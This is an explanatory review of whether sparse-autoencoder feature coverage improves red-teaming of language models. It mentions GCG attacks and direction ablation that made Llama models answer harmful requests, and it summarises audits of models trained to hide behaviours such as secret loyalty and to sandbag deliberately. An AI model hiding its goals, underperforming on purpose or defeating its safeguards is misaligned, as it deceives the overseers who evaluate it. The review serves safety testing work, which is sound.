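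How rare failures are also depends on the kind of change the tester considers. GCG's added text seldom worked on the two Llama models, but removing a single direction from their activations made them answer most requests in ways that most judges counted as harmful. Failures that are hard to cause by changing a prompt may therefore need only a small change inside the model. A score that counts thousands of neurons separately could easily miss a change along one such direction.

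## Would learned features be better units to cover than neurons?

Harel-Canada and colleagues objected that a single neuron can respond to cats, foxes and cars, so covering it doesn't show which of these a network has handled. One remedy is to count units with clearer meanings. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations into "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a request for help with a burglary. Feature coverage would be easier to interpret than neuron coverage, because a tester could read the names of the uncovered features. But it would keep most of neuron coverage's other weaknesses, and nobody appears to have tested whether it helps find failures.

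### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on activations from one layer of the model they are studying. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values, z. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z · W_dec + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. Each feature has a direction, the pattern of activations that the decoder adds when the feature is active. The full set of features is called the dictionary. A widely used dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 24,576 features, or about 32 for each number in the list of activations it describes, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

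Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give the usual quantity that training minimizes:

L = ‖x - x̂‖² + λ · Σ |z(i)|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with the constant λ setting the balance between them. The penalty grows with the total of the feature values, which keeps most features at zero on any one token. Suppose x is (3, 4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x exactly with values of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild x exactly, with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If this pattern is common, training will tend to give it its own feature.

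With F as the set of features and δ as a threshold, the feature coverage of a suite T is

FC(T) = |{ i ∈ F : z(i) > δ on at least one token of a prompt in T }| / |F|

Zhongzhi Li and colleagues use a narrower version, whose denominator includes only features that are active somewhere in a large reference collection and that a language model has judged relevant to the task. If 200 features meet both conditions and the new data activates 150 of them, coverage is 75% and the other 50 are gaps.

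### Do features have clearer meanings?

Many learned features have a meaning that a tester can recognize. In the dictionary that Zhongzhi Li and colleagues used, the ten pieces of text that most strongly activated feature 2039 were all about robbery, burglary or theft. For feature 17612, they were mostly about cheating in tests. A tester who saw that the tests had not covered feature 2039 would know what kind of prompt to write, but could not learn this from an inactive neuron.

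Feature names are less certain than they look. Researchers usually get them by showing a language model the text that activates a feature most strongly, which leaves out weaker activations. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) warns that such explanations can be too broad or mix several meanings, and treats each name as a hypothesis to test on new examples. Some features have no clear meaning. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes one that was active on 20% of tokens without representing anything recognizable. If tokens were independent, a 20-token prompt would cover that feature 99% of the time.

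Sparse autoencoders also have a problem called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A burglary feature might become separate features for banks, houses and shops. A test suite that mentions only bank burglaries would cover the single feature in the smaller dictionary but only one of three in the larger one. Both scores would be correct, because each measures coverage of a different set of features.

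Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both. Separate features for the two directions would have a total penalty of 2λ. A single dog feature that points along their sum would need a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training may therefore produce an animal feature that is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. A test suite whose only animals are dogs would leave that feature uncovered, and a tester would wrongly conclude that no prompt mentioned an animal.

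*Tree SAE* tries to learn such hierarchies explicitly, and shows that knowing when features are active is not enough to identify a hierarchy. Most of the narrower, interpretable features were active only when a common but meaningless feature was also active, so they looked like special cases of it.

Neurons may also be less mixed than the objection assumes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in modern models have one main job. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative responses taken separately) had one main job, and another 7% or so had two related jobs. Cammarata calls the one-job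 claim a working hypothesis and says that the share depends on how one treats weak activations, such as a Titanic neuron's weak response to stories about other voyages.

At a low threshold, any text about a sea voyage would cover the Titanic neuron. A higher threshold might lose little information. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. If these findings hold up, switching to features would solve a fairly small problem in modern language models. The problem may have been larger in the image classifiers used in the coverage studies. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early photograph classifier, were interpretable when researchers first studied it.

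### What the dictionary leaves out

Neuron coverage counts every neuron in the layers a tester chooses, but feature coverage misses some of the information in the activations because a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs them perfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated this loss by replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders then available. The language model usually became as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but replied that it is difficult to express the loss as computing power because the right scaling curve is hard to find. Newer autoencoders may do better.

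*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why a dictionary may lack a concept. The model may not represent the concept in a form the autoencoder can capture, the limit on active features may exclude it, or the training text may rarely mention it. Even with a good dictionary, the encoder may activate the wrong features for a particular input. Training on more examples of rare concepts helps with their scarcity in the text, but not necessarily with the other problems.

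These omissions are serious for red-teaming because an unusual failure may depend on a concept too rare to have a feature. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* that their feature-based method can detect gaps only for concepts in the dictionary. A suite could therefore cover every feature and still miss a failure that depends on a missing concept. Similarly, if an image classifier has no neuron for the shape of a hull, neuron coverage won't show that its tests lack a ship in a dry dock.

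Features also cannot contain information that the activations lack, because the encoder computes them from the activations. They can only make the information in the activations easier to use.

### Common and rare features

Saturation depends on how often features are active. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, independently. A suite of 100 prompts with 200 tokens each contains 20,000 tokens, so the chance of covering the feature is

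1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

A feature that is active on one token in 10 million has only a 0.2% chance of activating at least once in this suite, and a 2% chance in 1,000 such prompts. Raising the chance to 86% would take 100,000 prompts.

The overall score therefore depends on how many rare features the dictionary contains. The table compares a dictionary of 20,000 common features with one that adds 80,000 rare ones.

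| Dictionary | Coverage by 100 prompts | Coverage by 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 common features | 86% | almost 100% |
| The same, plus 80,000 rare features | 17% | 22% |

Both rows use the same model and prompts. With the smaller dictionary, the score is close to its maximum after a modest number of prompts, but with the larger one it looks very low. Neither score shows how much of the model's behavior remains untested.

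A real feature's activations are correlated from token to token, since a text about burglary will probably activate a burglary feature many times. If the common feature is active in runs of 20 tokens, 100 prompts have only about a 10% chance of covering it. But red-teamers choose their text deliberately, so features for weapons or fraud may be far more common in their prompts than in ordinary text.

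Some features are never active, and these "dead" features keep coverage below 100% whatever the tester does. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) discourages them with a training term that penalizes any feature active less often than a set minimum. This makes sense for building an autoencoder, but it would probably also raise the coverage score of an unchanged set of prompts. Zhongzhi Li and colleagues exclude dead features by counting only those that are active in a reference collection. The score then depends on the collection, and it cannot show that the prompts miss a concept if the collection lacks that concept too.

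Bohacek and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was active, rather than whether it was ever active. For each item in a benchmark, they averaged a feature's activation over the tokens, so that long items would not count for more. They then divided the feature's total by the average total for all features. Using a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, they found that only 314 features, about 1%, were missing across ten benchmarks, so a yes-or-no score would have been close to 99%. The graded score showed that a few features dominated, including one for English Premier League football, while features for how an assistant should handle roleplay had very little coverage.

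This addresses saturation better than changing the unit does, and testers could grade neuron activations in the same way. Someone would still have to decide which gaps matter. A language model classified only 4.9% to 34.5% of the features as relevant to any one benchmark, so most low scores would not be a concern.

### Why covering a feature once is not enough

Feature coverage, like neuron coverage, counts a unit as covered if any prompt activates it. A prompt about explosives and a separate request for a short story would together cover the explosives and story features, but the model might fail only when someone asks for a story about making explosives. Counting pairs of features that activate on the same prompt would reveal this gap, but a dictionary of 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs, and a failure may depend on three or more features together.

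Good and bad outputs can also share a feature, as they can share a neuron. If the model gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts that activate the burglary feature, one such prompt covers the feature but has a 98% chance of missing the failure, however clearly the feature is named.

Not all features affect what a model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the prompt, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the answer. Covering an input feature shows that a prompt contained a pattern, but not that it tested a behavior. OpenAI researchers compared features selected by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, with the features whose activation differed most. More of those selected by attribution could steer a model toward or away from misaligned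 behavior. Weighting coverage by attribution might therefore help, but the score would then measure influence on particular outputs as well as variety.

### Experiments with features and learned directions

No published experiment appears to have selected or generated test prompts by their coverage of sparse-autoencoder features and then counted the failures those prompts revealed. The closest experiment is the RACC study by Wei and colleagues, which used a simpler kind of learned direction.

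They recorded a chat model's middle-layer activations on 100 harmful prompts. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept 64 of them. A direction does not have to match a single concept, and the method does not favor directions that are active on only a few prompts. Three of their criteria score individual directions, and three score combinations, such as pairs of directions active on the same prompt.

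These criteria were much less sensitive to irrelevant text than neuron-level ones. Adding harmless requests to a suite raised the average of the six scores by only 0.76% on SorryBench and 2.68% on ORBench. The criteria had a smaller advantage in detecting successful attacks. Adding such attacks raised the average by 7.67% and 17.89%, but adding random harmful prompts from the same collections raised it by 5.82% and 11.02%. This gap was only one or two percentage points larger than with neuron-level criteria.

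The most relevant experiment used a pool of attack prompts from SorryBench, 70% of which had failed. Wei and colleagues grouped the prompts into batches, each from a single category of harm, and ranked the batches by how much coverage they added. The table shows how many successful attacks were in the first half of the ranking.

| Model | Individual directions | Combinations of directions | All six criteria | Neuron-level criteria |
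|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 140 | 144 | 147 | 112 |
| Llama-2-7B | 93 | 74 | 81 | 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 108 | 128 | 103 | 82 |

Learned directions did better on all three models, though on Llama the advantage of combinations was only two attacks. The batches selected by individual directions also included more categories of harm, with an average of 38.1 compared with 33.1 for those selected by neurons. Wei and colleagues did not compare these rankings with a random order or one based on the variety of the text. They also ranked attacks whose outcomes they already knew, so the experiment shows that coverage can help prioritize a pool of existing attacks, not that it can lead to new kinds of attack.

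Another of their results suggests it might do the opposite. When they derived the directions from two categories of harm, prompts from two other categories scored 25.1% lower on average than prompts from the original two. They present this as evidence that the criteria measure the intended concepts. For a red-teamer, it also means that the score is higher for the kinds of harm someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text should have less of this problem.

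Coverage still saturated with learned directions. On Qwen, the share of directions that passed the threshold started at 0.99 and the share of pairs at 1.00, so neither score could rise much.

The best evidence for coverage of actual sparse-autoencoder features comes from a study of training data. Zhongzhi Li and colleagues generated examples to activate features that were missing from a dataset and used them to train a model to detect toxic requests. Coverage correlated with the trained model's performance at 0.95 across datasets. With the total fixed at 200 examples, performance also rose as they covered 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing features, so the amount of data cannot explain the improvement. Performance still depended on the threshold, and fell when they set it too high. However, good training examples are not necessarily good tests, and the study measured a detector's accuracy,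 not the number of failures found.

Other researchers have used features to analyze existing tests. Bohacek and colleagues weighted a model's benchmark results by feature activation to find concepts on which the model did badly, and recovered known weaknesses such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses features to find kinds of text on which two models perform differently. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) uses autoencoders to create adversarial text, but not to measure coverage.

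*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features help investigators find hidden behaviors in language models. The researchers trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then questioned each version and made ten guesses about the behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Sparse-autoencoder features provided little benefit on any type of model. The three most successful tools used another language model to write a varied set of prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

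The agent saw features from 50 generic prompts and did not use them to look for untested areas, so this was not a test of coverage. The autoencoder may also have lacked features for behaviors that the researchers added later. But the result shows that varied prompts can reveal hidden behavior without any measurement of the model's internals, and feature coverage would have to improve on that.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a less clear case. Its investigators looked for models that deliberately performed below their ability, and did not use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. In a check after they knew the answers, they found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in two of the models. They remained divided on whether finding these features earlier would have helped.

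### How complete can a list of features be?

A coverage percentage needs a meaningful total, which for features would be a fairly complete list of what a model can represent. Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to produce such a list. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly.

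*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. It now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey still considers activations important, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. But while a monitor can be useful if it recognizes a few dangerous states, a coverage percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many states the list omits.
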